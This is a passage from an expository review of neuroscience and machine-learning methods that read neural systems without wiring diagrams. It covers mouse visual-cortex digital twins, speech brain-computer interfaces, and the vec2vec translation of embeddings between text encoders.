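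Whittington and Dorrell think the same costs can also determine which algorithm a network learns. In their example, an artificial network has to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and it also receives a third input that gives away the answer. The network learns to read this third input with two neurons if the signal is strong, but if it is weak, the network uses four neurons, one for each combination of the first two inputs. Looking at single neurons makes it obvious which method the network has learned, and they show that the difference in energy cost can explain which one it learns.

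The head-direction system supports part of Whittington and Dorrell's case. Neuroscientists found cells that each prefer one direction, and theorists proposed the ring attractor from such findings long before anyone could see the ring in the activity. Benas and colleagues' simulations also support it, because the single-cell maps together kept traces of the wiring that were not visible in the torus. Whittington and Dorrell give the example of grid cells and place cells (which typically fire in one part of a room). The two can look much alike in a simple plot of population activity, although they seem to serve different purposes. They admit that this example is slightly unfair, because other analyses of the population would distinguish the two types of cell.

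But general principles can also lead to the wrong details. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues argued from symmetry and resistance to noise that the connections and the activity bump in an insect's compass should both be cosine-shaped. They found strong agreement with the anatomy of the fly and the locust. Yet the fly's bump is narrower than they predicted, and Kim and colleagues' experiments favoured narrow excitation over cosine-shaped connections. Whittington and Dorrell could reply that the mismatch concerns the implementation and that the algorithm is the same.

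Their argument depends on learning or evolution having favoured efficient solutions to the task a researcher has in mind. If that is true of a brain, it is more reasonable to expect its neurons to line up with the task's variables. Engineers designed the 6502 chip, so there was no reason to expect its transistors to line up with the variables in a game, and the ones tuned to brightness were misleading.

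Head direction is also an unusually easy case because the task is known and simple. Whittington and Dorrell concede that many of the field's successes are of this kind. They consider their thesis far from established, because testing it properly would require researchers to know what a brain area computes and then work out its algorithm.

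## Models of visual cortex trained on activity alone

Neuroscientists can predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex will respond to a video the mouse has never seen. They had no wiring diagram when they began modeling the visual cortex in mice, and its task is much harder to state than a compass's. They record thousands of neurons while the mouse watches other videos, then fit an artificial network to predict the neurons' activity from the video. This approach uses large amounts of recorded activity in place of the wiring and task that Lappalainen and colleagues' fly model needed.

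### Fitting a network to the recordings

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice for *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. The mice were awake and could walk on a treadmill, but a mount held their heads still in front of a monitor. A microscope measured calcium signals more than six times a second while a camera filmed one eye.

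The network has four parts. One uses the position of the eye to work out how the monitor looked from the mouse's point of view. Another turns running speed and pupil size into a description of the mouse's state, such as how attentive it was. Both feed into the core, which does most of the work. The core converts the video into features, numbers that measure how strongly certain patterns are present at each place in the scene, and it retains some information from earlier frames. Finally, the readout predicts each neuron's activity from the features at one location:

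predicted activity = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + … + weight 512 × feature 512

Every neuron has its own location and its own 512 weights, but all the neurons share the core. Training adjusts the four parts together to make the predictions match the recordings. The network has no connections between recorded neurons, so none of its parameters represents the strength of a synapse.

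The model used some prior knowledge. Each recording came with the video, the eye position and the running speed, so the data were labelled. The readout also assumes that each neuron responds to one small part of the scene, which neuroscientists already knew. But most details of the design made little difference. Removing the eye-position part lowered accuracy by 2.3%, and removing the part for running and pupil size lowered it by 2.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute most of their improvement over earlier models to far more data.

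They measured accuracy with a normalised correlation:

score = correlation between predicted and recorded activity ÷ highest correlation a perfect model could reach

The division is necessary because a neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same video. In a hypothetical example, if the predictions have a correlation of 0.45 with the recordings and noise would limit even a perfect model to 0.60, the score is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. Wang and colleagues' network scored 25–46% higher than the previous best model of this kind when trained on the same recordings.

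### New mice and new kinds of stimuli

Researchers can match individual neurons between worms, but not between the cortices of different mice, so Wang and colleagues reused only the core of their model across mice. They trained it on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, about 66,000 neurons in total, and then froze it. For each new mouse, they fitted the other three parts.

The new models needed less than 30 minutes of recordings to exceed a median score of 0.65 in all four mice tested, while models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The core had evidently learned something about mouse vision in general. It therefore plays part of the role that knowledge of the architecture played in the fly model, although Wang and colleagues obtained it from other animals' activity instead of from anatomy.

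The models were trained on videos of natural scenes, but they also predicted responses to stimuli that no part of the model had been trained on: still photographs, drifting patches of stripes, flashing dots, moving noise and clouds of moving dots. For the drifting stripes, 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching natural video were enough to reach a median score above 0.55. Again, models trained from scratch needed more than an hour.

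Wang and colleagues then compared the tuning of about 30,000 real neurons with that of their counterparts in the model. For the 11% with the strongest orientation tuning in the model, the real and predicted preferred orientations differed by a median of 4°. With a looser threshold that included 43% of the neurons, the median difference was 7°. An experimenter could therefore measure the tuning of such neurons in the model and save the limited recording time for something else. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, compares this to a pilot practising in a flight simulator.

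### Seeing only some of the units

The microscope recorded roughly 8,000 to 10,000 neurons in each new mouse, a small fraction of its visual cortex. To find out how much the missing neurons matter, Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019), in *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks from Many Partial Recordings*, simulated partial recordings in artificial networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They recorded a random subset of the units in one layer, together with all ten output units, and then switched to another subset. They usually did this ten times. They then trained a second network to predict the outputs from these recordings, replacing each missing value with that unit's average.

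When each subset contained about 20% of the layer, the predictions were nearly as good as with the whole layer. Wider layers needed a smaller percentage. Many small subsets could also largely substitute for a few big ones, which helps experimenters who can image different neurons on different days.

Although each recording covered only 20% of the units, ten random subsets of that size together miss only about 11%, so most units appeared in some recording. The result is therefore mainly evidence about how many units an experimenter has to record at once, and much weaker evidence about units that nobody ever records. The outputs were also visible throughout. Arani and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists would need to record far more neurons than they did at the time to approximate what a real neural system does.

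They recovered the relation between a layer's activity and the output, but none of the connections in between. Under the definition they adopt, predicting a system's outputs with low error counts as understanding it. By that definition, simulating the 6502 chip would already have counted as understanding it, a conclusion that Kording and Jonas did not accept two years earlier.

### Structure predicted from activity

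In one mouse, researchers could check the fitted numbers against the anatomy. The MICrONS project recorded neurons in about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then sliced the same tissue and imaged it with an electron microscope. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports around 75,000 recorded neurons, more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

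Wang and colleagues fitted their model to the recordings without using the anatomy. The project had only about 42 minutes of training data for each group of neurons. The shared core raised the median scores from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. The locations the readout learned formed an orderly map of the scene across the cortex. The map reversed direction at the border of the primary visual cortex (V1), as earlier studies had found.

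The 512 weights also contained information about anatomy. A simple classifier used them to predict which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to:

| Property predicted from a neuron's weights | Average accuracy across categories | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Visual area (4 areas) | 68% | 25% |
| Excitatory cell type, defined by shape (11 types) | 32% | 9% |

An accuracy of 32% is well above chance, but the classifier still gets most cells wrong. Some of this accuracy may be an artefact of depth. Different cell types lie at different depths, and recordings from deeper neurons are noisier, so the weights might reflect a neuron's depth instead of its type. Wang and colleagues found that adding the weights to a classifier that already had the depth improved its predictions significantly. Depth therefore can't explain all of the accuracy, but the test does not show how much of the 32% is due to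 it.

Connections between neurons are harder to predict from activity. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* used the model to separate what each neuron responds to from where in the scene it responds. Neurons that respond to similar things were more likely to be connected, both within a visual area and between areas. Responding to similar locations in the scene did not help predict connections once the researchers had accounted for how close the cells' axons and dendrites came to each other. Cells that received synapses from the same neuron also responded more similarly than this rule for pairs would predict.

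So a model trained without wiring data helped researchers discover a rule about wiring. But the rule describes a tendency across many pairs of neurons, and nobody could use it to draw the wiring diagram. Two neurons may respond alike just because they share an input, as in the worm. The researchers also needed the electron microscope images to find the rule and to know which cells were close enough to connect.

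### Designing an image for one neuron

A model that predicts a neuron's response to any image can also be used to find an image that produces a chosen response. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* describes a procedure that starts with random noise. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's predicted firing rate, changes all the pixels slightly to bring that rate closer to the target, and repeats these two steps.

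Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image has only two pixels and the model is:

predicted rate = 5 + 3 × pixel 1 − 2 × pixel 2

If both pixels start at 1, the predicted rate is 6. Brightening pixel 1 or darkening pixel 2 raises the rate, but pixel 1 has the larger effect. The procedure therefore changes pixel 1 more, for example raising it to 1.3 while lowering pixel 2 to 0.8. The predicted rate is now 5 + 3.9 − 1.6 = 7.3. In a real model, the effect of each pixel depends on the other pixels, so the procedure must recalculate the effects after every step.

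An image designed using a model might exploit a quirk of that model, so researchers have to test it on the animal. Walker and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2019, called an "inception loop". Researchers record neurons, fit a model to the recordings, use it to design images, and show these to the animal while recording the same neurons. In mouse V1, images designed for particular neurons excited them more than control images did. Many of the designed images contained more complex patterns than the striped patches neuroscientists had commonly considered ideal for V1 cells.

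The same year, Bashivan and colleagues tested designed images in monkeys, in a later visual area, V4. They could push activity at chosen recording sites above the levels that natural images produced. They also had partial success in controlling several sites independently, even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the scene.

Later studies have used designed images to ask more detailed questions about single neurons. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used inception loops, starting with 5,100 photographs, to look for changes to an image that leave a neuron's response the same. In the MICrONS data, the same method showed that neurons in the upper layers of V1 tolerated more such changes than the neurons that sent them signals. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* looked for the images that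 activate V4 neurons least as well as most. The study designed images from several random starting points and also screened 1.2 million photographs. By comparison, the mice in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* saw at most about 53,000 images.

These experiments changed the activity of chosen neurons without any knowledge of their wiring. However, they did so only by controlling what the animal saw, and their target was a firing rate rather than a change in behaviour. Stimulating neurons directly raises other problems.

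Designed images also test models more strictly. Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* reports that leading models seemed to predict brain activity equally well until researchers used them to make images that should control neurons' firing precisely. Tests of these images in monkeys revealed differences between the models. Models may therefore have learned different things even if they score the same on rankings such as Brain-Score, which The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes as an effort to evaluate models by how well they predict neural responses.

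### Looking inside the model

Even a model that passed both tests might process images differently from a mouse. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined Wang and colleagues' network much as a physiologist would examine a brain. They showed it stripes and other moving patterns, recorded its units' responses at each stage, and compared these with the responses of neurons in the mouse retina and V1.

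The recurrent stage, the part of the core that carries information forward in time, was the most similar to V1. It averaged 0.53 on four standard similarity measures, compared with 0.21–0.32 for the earlier stages that Bertram and colleagues report. Some units in those earlier stages were strongly active whatever the stimulus, and these have no counterpart in the retina. The readout units fell into sharply separate groups with nearly identical responses within each group, whereas the responses of V1 neurons vary smoothly. The model's final predictions also varied smoothly, but only because it mixed many of these unrealistic features.

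Bertram and colleagues conclude that the network is only a "partial digital twin". They studied a single model with a limited set of stimuli, and one of their measures is new, so the exact scores may change. But the broader result is that fitting the outputs of visual cortex does not determine the steps that produce them. This resembles the result from the crab's stomach circuit, where very different settings produced the same rhythm.

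### Does predicting the brain explain it?

Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on foundation models of human or mouse brains, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Meta released its model of human brain responses in March 2026 and described it in *Introducing TRIBE v2*. On 11 November *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether such an explanation requires a model of the body.

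Two years earlier, in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) had proposed a route from prediction to explanation, in which researchers build digital twins of sensory systems and then reverse engineer them with the methods used on artificial networks. Researchers can inspect every weight in a twin, switch off any unit and run as many experiments as they like, none of which is possible in a living cortex. The wiring rule from MICrONS shows what a twin can contribute, because researchers used one to separate two properties that are mixed together in the recordings.

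A common objection is that the twin may be as hard to understand as the brain. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* contrasts such models with theories short enough for a person to run through mentally, such as the ring attractor, which reduces the behaviour of head-direction cells to a single equation. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* asks whether anyone will be able to compress a model with so many parameters into something comparable.

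Supporters can reply that the model can be made smaller. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, for instance, describes two-layer models for V1 in mice and monkeys. Bertram and colleagues' findings are harder for supporters to answer. If the twin computes its predictions differently from the cortex, even a perfect explanation of the twin could be wrong about the mouse. A mechanism found in the model is therefore a hypothesis that someone still has to test by intervening in the animal. The same applies to models built from anatomy. *Connectomes* calls a simulation based on a connectome "a twin of the wiring", since it runs under assumed rules and in a single state.

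The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues for modelling the body because brains evolved together with bodies and work through them. A freely moving mouse changes what it sees whenever it turns its head, but the mice in Wang and colleagues' experiments could not affect the video they watched. The team's model takes running and pupil size as inputs but does not predict what the mouse will do next or how its movements will alter the next image.

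Wang and colleagues' model, however, lost less than 3% of its accuracy when they removed either source of information about the mouse's behaviour, so a body seems unnecessary for predicting how a head-fixed mouse responds to video. Because the mouse's head was fixed, though, the experiment cannot show how much the body matters when the animal moves freely. Adding a simulated body can also make it harder to tell what the brain model contributes, as with the virtual fly that walked under the control of a worm's connectome.

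How much of the body to include probably depends on what the model is meant to explain. Mineault and colleagues (2024) propose sensory twins and embodied twins as separate projects. The embodied twins would be trained on both brain activity and behaviour and placed in a virtual environment. Wang and colleagues want to extend their approach to freely moving animals. With recordings from such animals, researchers could fit models with and without a body to the same neurons and see which better predicts the effects of an intervention new to both.

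## Speech decoded from human cortex without a wiring diagram

The models of visual cortex predict activity from what an animal sees. A speech brain-computer interface works in the other direction, using recorded activity to identify the words a person is trying to say. Most people who have tested recent ones have lost intelligible speech to a stroke or to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling muscles. Nobody has mapped the connections between the neurons these devices record, and the decoding doesn't require such a map.

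### From electrodes to a sentence

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a system that a man with ALS used at home. Surgeons had placed four small grids, each with 64 electrodes, in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Each electrode picks up the voltage around its tip. A computer filters out slow fluctuations and counts a "threshold crossing" whenever the voltage dips below −4.5 times its usual size, which normally means that a nearby neuron has fired. The count does not show which neuron fired. The computer also measures the filtered signal's power, so the 256 electrodes provide 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.

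Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns these numbers into probabilities for 39 English phonemes (the sounds that make up words), silence, and a "blank" that means no new sound. The blank helps in training because nobody knows exactly when the man attempts each sound. The researchers know only the sentence, and therefore the order of its phonemes, so they train the network to make that order likely whatever the timing. For the word "see", the outputs "S, S, EE" and "S, blank, EE" are equally acceptable.

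A language model then picks the words. In simplified form, each candidate gets a score:

score = probability from the brain activity × probability from the language model

Suppose someone is trying to say "the batter swung the bat". For the last word, the network gives "pat" a probability of 0.6 and "bat" 0.4 (all numbers here are invented), because the mouth forms the two sounds similarly. Given the preceding words, the language model gives "pat" 0.001 and "bat" 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities gives scores of 0.0006 for "pat" and 0.2 for "bat", so the system prints "bat". Real systems compare whole sentences this way.

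### Speed and accuracy since 2023

Willett, Kunz and colleagues were the first to decode a large vocabulary (*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, 2023). They used 128 electrodes in a woman with ALS. They measured accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the error rate was 23.8%, which is too high for everyday use.

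A year later, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results for the man with 256 electrodes. He had a working 50-word system after half an hour of training and a 125,000-word system the next day.

Attempting to speak is tiring for many people with paralysis, so Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) asked in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* whether imagining speech would be enough. They found traces of imagined words in the motor cortex of all four participants and decoded imagined sentences in real time for three. They trained the decoders on up to an hour of imagined sentences, combined with older recordings of attempted speech.

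| Test | People | Training data | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted speech, 2023 | 1 | about 17 hours | 50 | 62 | 9.1% |
| Attempted speech, 2023 | 1 | about 17 hours | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Attempted speech, 2024, first day | 1 | 30 minutes | 50 | — | 0.4% |
| Attempted speech, 2024, second day | 1 | 1.9 hours | 125,000 | — | 9.8% |
| Attempted speech, 2024, last five tests | 1 | 8 months of sessions | 125,000 | 31.6 | 2.5% |
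| Attempted speech, 2026, with voice | 1 | over 19 months of sessions | 125,000 | 30.6 | 0.8% |
| Attempted speech, 2026, mouthed silently | 1 | over 19 months of sessions | 125,000 | 49.7 | 3.5% |
| Imagined speech, 2025 | 3 | up to 1 hour, plus attempted speech | 50 | — | 14–33% |
| Imagined speech, 2025 | 2 | up to 1 hour, plus attempted speech | 125,000 | — | 26–54% |

The 2024 and 2026 rows all come from the same man, so they are weak evidence of how well the next person would do. He was also copying sentences from a screen. At home, he used the system for more than 3,800 hours to say what he liked, averaging 56 words per minute. He rated 53% of 183,060 sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13% himself, and rated 26% as mostly correct. That is less impressive than getting 99.2% of words right, though he often ran several sentences together, and one wrong word keeps a long utterance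 from being exactly right. His other options, a head-controlled mouse and an interpreter who knew his speech well, each gave him fewer than seven words per minute.

Systems can also decode speech from electrodes on the surface of the brain. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a review, lists one with 253 electrodes that reached 78 words per minute, with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and an error rate of 25.5%.

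A good part of the progress comes from software. *MAS-BIT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used stored recordings from the same woman and man. One copy of a language model drafts a sentence from the network's internal features, a second drafts one from the phoneme probabilities, and a third writes the final version from both drafts and the neural features. The error rate was 6.9% for the woman and 3.6% for the man on the main public test. A more conventional system, with a separate phoneme stage, had already reached 6.35% for the woman. But these decoders process the whole sentence before producing any text, so they could not yet show words as a person speaks.

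### The knowledge that replaces the wiring

The designers do need to know where to put the electrodes. Before the man's operation, Card and colleagues used brain scans to find the main landmarks and to confirm that his left hemisphere was dominant for language, then fitted a published atlas of cortical areas to his brain. This is knowledge of architecture at the level of regions, and it can be wrong. Two of the woman's four grids were in part of Broca's area, which researchers had long linked to speech production. Willett and colleagues could identify movements, phonemes or words with less than 12% accuracy from those grids, but they could tell 50 words apart with 94% accuracy from the other two, which were in an area called 6v.

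More electrodes within a good area improve decoding. Using both grids in 6v instead of only the better one cut the woman's error rate from 32% to 21%, and each doubling of the number of electrodes nearly halved it.

The decoders also depend on labelled data. The person tries to say a sentence shown on a screen, so the researchers know which words the activity should be decoded into. To get more out of these labels, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, first trained a network on 367 hours of recordings without using any labels. They hid stretches of each recording and had the network fill them in. About 98 hours came from people and 269 from monkeys, which were mostly moving their arms.

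When the network fed directly into a language model, the extra training helped only slightly with attempted speech. Training on the human recordings lowered the error rate from 16.5% to 15.8% for the woman and from 12.2% to 11.4% for the man, and adding monkey recordings lowered the rates only to 15.7% and 11.1%. The extra training helped more with imagined speech, which had only 500 labelled sentences from the woman and 712 from the man. Unlabelled recordings seem most useful when labels are scarce, but all these decoders still needed some labelled speech.

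Most of the systems also contain a list of the language's phonemes, a pronouncing dictionary and the statistics of its words. The woman's results show how much the word statistics matter. The network decoded phonemes from her brain activity about equally well with a 50-word vocabulary (21.4% error rate) and a 125,000-word vocabulary (19.7%), but the word error rate was 9.1% with the small vocabulary and 23.8% with the large one. Willett and colleagues later reduced the 23.8% to 17.4% by applying a better language model to the same phoneme probabilities.

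*End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) describes a decoder that turns the man's recordings directly into letters, without the help of a language model. It gets 23.8% of characters wrong, even on the sentences the researchers used to choose its best version. A reader could probably guess some of the words, but almost every sentence would contain mistakes.

Knowledge of English also makes errors harder to spot. One sentence from the man's daily use, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", is good English, but he rated it only mostly correct. As with pictures reconstructed from visual cortex, it is therefore hard to tell how much of the decoded text came from the brain.

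Zhang and colleagues tested whether their two-draft system's corrections depended on the neural recording or were just good guesses about English. In 64 validation sentences, the final version was exactly right even though both drafts were wrong and no recombination of their words would have fixed them. When the researchers blanked out the neural features available to the final stage, it got none of these 64 right, so the corrections did depend on the recording.

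### One decoder for several people

As with mice, no one can match individual neurons between two people, and surgeons never put the electrodes in exactly the same place. Researchers usually solve this in a similar way, using a shared network with a separate input layer for each person that converts their signals into a common form.

*Cross-subject decoding of human neural data for speech Brain Computer Interfaces* applied this approach to the woman and the man together, and the joint decoder matched or beat decoders trained on either alone. In *MAS-BIT*, joint training lowered the error rate from 8.0% to 6.9% for her and from 4.1% to 3.6% for him. Joint training helped much more in a study of six people reviewed in *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), cutting the error rate by an average of 51%. Fewer than 200 sentences from a new user were enough to bring the error rate below 7%.

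Another method is to align different patients' recordings before training the decoder. Spalding, Duraivel and colleagues (2026), in *Shared latent representations of speech production for cross-patient speech decoding*, recorded from dense electrode grids on the surface of the brain. For each patient, they looked for combinations of electrode signals that rose and fell in the same way as combinations from other patients. Decoders trained on aligned data from several patients outperformed those trained on a single patient's data.

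Pooling would not help if each brain had its own unrelated code for speech. Willett and colleagues found some direct evidence of a common code. Consonants that the mouth forms in similar ways produced similar activity in the woman's cortex, and this pattern of similarities correlated at 0.61 with measurements of a normal speaker's mouth movements. Her cortex had kept this organisation for years after she lost intelligible speech. Similar bodies probably explain much of the common code, since everyone makes an M by closing the lips.

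Transfer seems less dependable when a model has to do several tasks. In *BrainWideBench*, Andre, Mahato and colleagues (2026) trained models on recordings from 126 mice and tested them on 13 others. Training on many mice helped overall, but no method did well on all three tasks: decoding behaviour, predicting neural activity and identifying brain regions. The gain depended strongly on how closely a method's training resembled the test.

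### Why the decoder needs recalibrating

The activity that the electrodes record changes from day to day, which is called drift. The electrodes can shift slightly in the tissue, so that one neuron fades from a recording and another appears. Neurons also change how fast they fire. If an electrode records 20 threshold crossings per second on Monday and 26 on Tuesday, a decoder fitted on Monday may treat the extra six as part of a word.

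Subtracting each day's average from its readings removes some drift, such as the extra six crossings, and needs no labels. But if the electrode has picked up a new neuron that is most active for different sounds, the decoder itself has to change. Willett and colleagues gave the network a separate input layer for each day and had the woman attempt 260 to 480 sentences before each day's testing. In a later analysis, the decoder still worked without any new sentences from the test day, but its error rate was 30%, compared with 23.8% in the original tests.

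Recalibration has since become much less of a burden. In the 2024 study, the man asked for it on only three of the 29 days when he used the system only for personal use, and each time it took 20 sentences and about seven and a half minutes. The 2026 version adjusts itself in the background. After five or six new sentences, it creates a correction for the day and starts retraining on a mixture of new and old data, keeping a change only if it improves accuracy on sentences it has set aside. For the longer retraining between sessions, the researchers also used sentences from the man's ordinary conversations as labeled data if he had marked them as correct.

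Some methods also adapt without anyone confirming what the person said. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* describes a decoder that updates itself after each sentence, using several copies of the recording with different parts hidden. These updates largely prevented the loss of accuracy on later days.

This works because drift is gradual. Card and colleagues compared how strongly each electrode responded to speech on different days. For three of the four grids, the patterns stayed fairly similar over more than 18 months (above 0.6, where 1 means the same pattern). Surface electrodes may need even less recalibration. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual* (Luo, Angrick and colleagues, 2023) reports three months of use without any.

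### When the brain learns the decoder

The brain can also adapt to the decoder. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* discusses an experiment by Sadtler and colleagues (2014), who let monkeys move a cursor with activity in motor cortex and then changed the decoder. The monkeys had to change their neural activity to regain control. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* points out that researchers in such experiments, unlike those studying arm movements, know exactly how activity becomes movement, because they wrote the decoder and its only input is the recorded activity.

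A few patterns of joint activity account for most of what neurons in motor cortex do. Sadtler and colleagues found that monkeys quickly learned to use new decoders that used these patterns differently, but struggled with decoders that required new patterns.

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows the difference. Neurons A and B always fire at the same rate, normally 10 spikes per second. The monkey wants to move the cursor right at a speed of 10.

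| Decoder | Rates that give a speed of 10 | Does the monkey already produce such a pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Original: A + B − 20 | A = 15, B = 15 | Yes |
| First new decoder: 20 − A − B | A = 5, B = 5 | Yes |
| Second new decoder: A − B | A = 15, B = 5 | No |

With the first new decoder, the monkey only has to make both neurons fire more slowly instead of faster. With the second, the cursor does not move until A and B fire at different rates.

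It is unclear why the patterns are so few. *Neural manifold under plasticity* notes that simple laboratory tasks may require only a few, but connections between neurons can also produce them. If connections are the reason, wiring limits which decoders a monkey can easily learn. An experimenter could still find those limits from recordings without observing the synapses. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* reports a similar contrast in a simulated network performing a reaching task, where a change to the decoder disrupted performance only if it did not fit the network's existing patterns.

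People probably give speech decoders less of this help than the monkeys gave theirs. A monkey can see the cursor going wrong and correct it on the way, but a person sees a word on the screen only after trying to say it. When Card and colleagues replaced the man's decoder with a different type of network on day 600, they saw no temporary drop in accuracy. A drop might be expected if he had learned the quirks of the old decoder, but they did not test this formally. He did switch from using his voice to mouthing silently, but only because it took less effort.

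A trained artificial network whose weights no longer change cannot adapt to help a probe read it. Its activations depend on its input, and the probe's mistakes don't affect them, so the researcher has to do all the fitting. However, the same units are there every day. If the computation contains no randomness, the same input produces the same activations, so a probe that works today will not need recalibrating tomorrow.

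### What a working decoder says about speaking

These systems use phonemes because their designers chose to, so their success doesn't show that motor cortex stores words as strings of phonemes. Another decoder reads letters from the same man's cortex, with more errors, and that doesn't show that his motor cortex stores spellings. Separate analyses give better evidence of how motor cortex represents speech. For example, the comparison of the woman's neural activity for consonants with mouth movements suggests that the activity reflects how the mouth makes each sound.

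Decoding words from a speech area also doesn't mean that the activity there is producing speech. In one participant, Kunz and colleagues could decode with 92% accuracy which of seven words she was hearing, compared with 80% for words she was trying to say aloud. Imagined words also produced much the same patterns as attempted ones, but weaker. Kunz and colleagues suggest that imagined words may not move the mouth because the activity is too weak, because areas downstream block it, or because a separate signal of the intention to move, which they also found, acts as a gate. A decoder would work equally well in all three cases.

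The similarity between attempted and imagined speech raises privacy concerns, but the decoders are still far from being able to read thoughts. A decoder detected rising numbers while two participants silently counted shapes, but its output was mostly gibberish when participants thought freely about something such as a favourite film quote. Kunz and colleagues also trained a decoder for attempted speech to treat imagined sentences as silence, and it did so reliably in tests on stored recordings.

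A text decoder also leaves out much of the information in speech cortex. *Encoding of speech modes and loudness in ventral precentral gyrus* reports that a second decoder could identify in real time, with 94% accuracy, whether the man meant to say a word loudly or at normal volume. A system can therefore get nearly every word right and still omit part of what the speaker intended, such as loudness.

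In ordinary English, one sound helps predict the next, so a decoder may seem to read a later phoneme when it is reading an earlier one. Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* by having two participants attempt sequences with balanced combinations of phonemes. Before the participants began to speak, the activity already contained information about several upcoming phonemes, not just the first. Testing whether the brain uses this activity to order the sounds would require disturbing it before the person speaks and seeing whether the order changes.

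## Translating vectors from an unknown encoder without paired examples

The speech decoders all needed labelled recordings, made while a person tried to say known sentences. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to read a system without such labels or any knowledge of its structure. The system was a text encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so embeddings are useful for searching large collections of documents.

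Suppose someone steals a database of embeddings without the texts. The thief knows only that the texts are in English, and can't run the encoder or find out its architecture, weights or training data. Having another encoder doesn't help directly, because two encoders usually produce completely different numbers for the same sentence. Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, translates the stolen embeddings into those a known encoder would have produced for the same texts. The thief can run the known encoder on any text, and so can generate unlimited labelled data for learning to read the translated embeddings.

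### Matching two clouds of points

A small invented example shows how this can work. Each embedding has only two numbers, so we can draw it as a point on paper. The texts form three clusters in both encoders, but we know each cluster's topic only for the known encoder.

| Known encoder | Centre of cluster | Unknown encoder | Centre of cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | (3, 0) | P | (2, −2) |
| Cooking | (−1, 2) | Q | (0, 3) |
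| Law | (−2, −2) | R | (−2, −1) |

The clusters have different positions in the two spaces, but the distances between them match. Sport and law are 5.4 apart, as are Q and P. Sport and cooking are 4.5 apart, as are Q and R. Law and cooking are 4.1 apart, as are P and R. So Q must be sport, P law and R cooking. A quarter turn clockwise puts all three clusters in the right place, and no other rotation or reflection does. This turn moves a stolen embedding at (1, 2) to (2, −1), which is closest to sport, so the text is probably about sport.

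This works because the triangle is lopsided. If its sides were equal, three rotations would fit equally well. If the points formed a perfectly round cloud, every rotation would fit, as it does for the loop of activity in the mouse's compass.

*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* explains that unpaired examples cannot determine the translation if some rearrangement of the data leaves its overall distribution unchanged. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (2020) demonstrates this with a network trained to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. The correct translation keeps each digit the same. But if 3s and 5s were equally common, a network that swapped them would produce an equally convincing collection of digits, and the study found that networks do learn such wrong translations.

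### How vec2vec works

Vec2vec learns its translation by training several small networks. Each encoder has an input adapter, which converts its embeddings into a shared space, and an output adapter, which converts them back. A network that both encoders share sits in between:

translated embedding = output adapter of known encoder (shared network (input adapter of unknown encoder (stolen embedding)))

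Nobody can show these networks a correct translation, so Jha and colleagues train them to meet four indirect requirements:

- **Adversarial training.** Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to fool it. Other discriminators do the same in the shared space, so that the two encoders' embeddings become hard to tell apart there.
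- **Reconstruction.** Converting an embedding into the shared space and back to its own encoder's format should return the original.
- **Cycle consistency.** Translating an embedding into the other encoder's format and back should also return the original.
- **Preserving similarities.** Two embeddings should be about as similar after translation as they were before.

The first three requirements are not enough to preserve meaning. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) makes this point about adversarial training combined with cycle consistency. In the example above, a translator could send the sport cluster to law and the law cluster to sport, then swap them again on the way back. If the clusters had the same size and shape, the discriminator could not detect the swap, and every embedding would return to where it started. The swap would violate the fourth requirement, because sport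 and law are at different distances from cooking.

### Results for each pair of encoders

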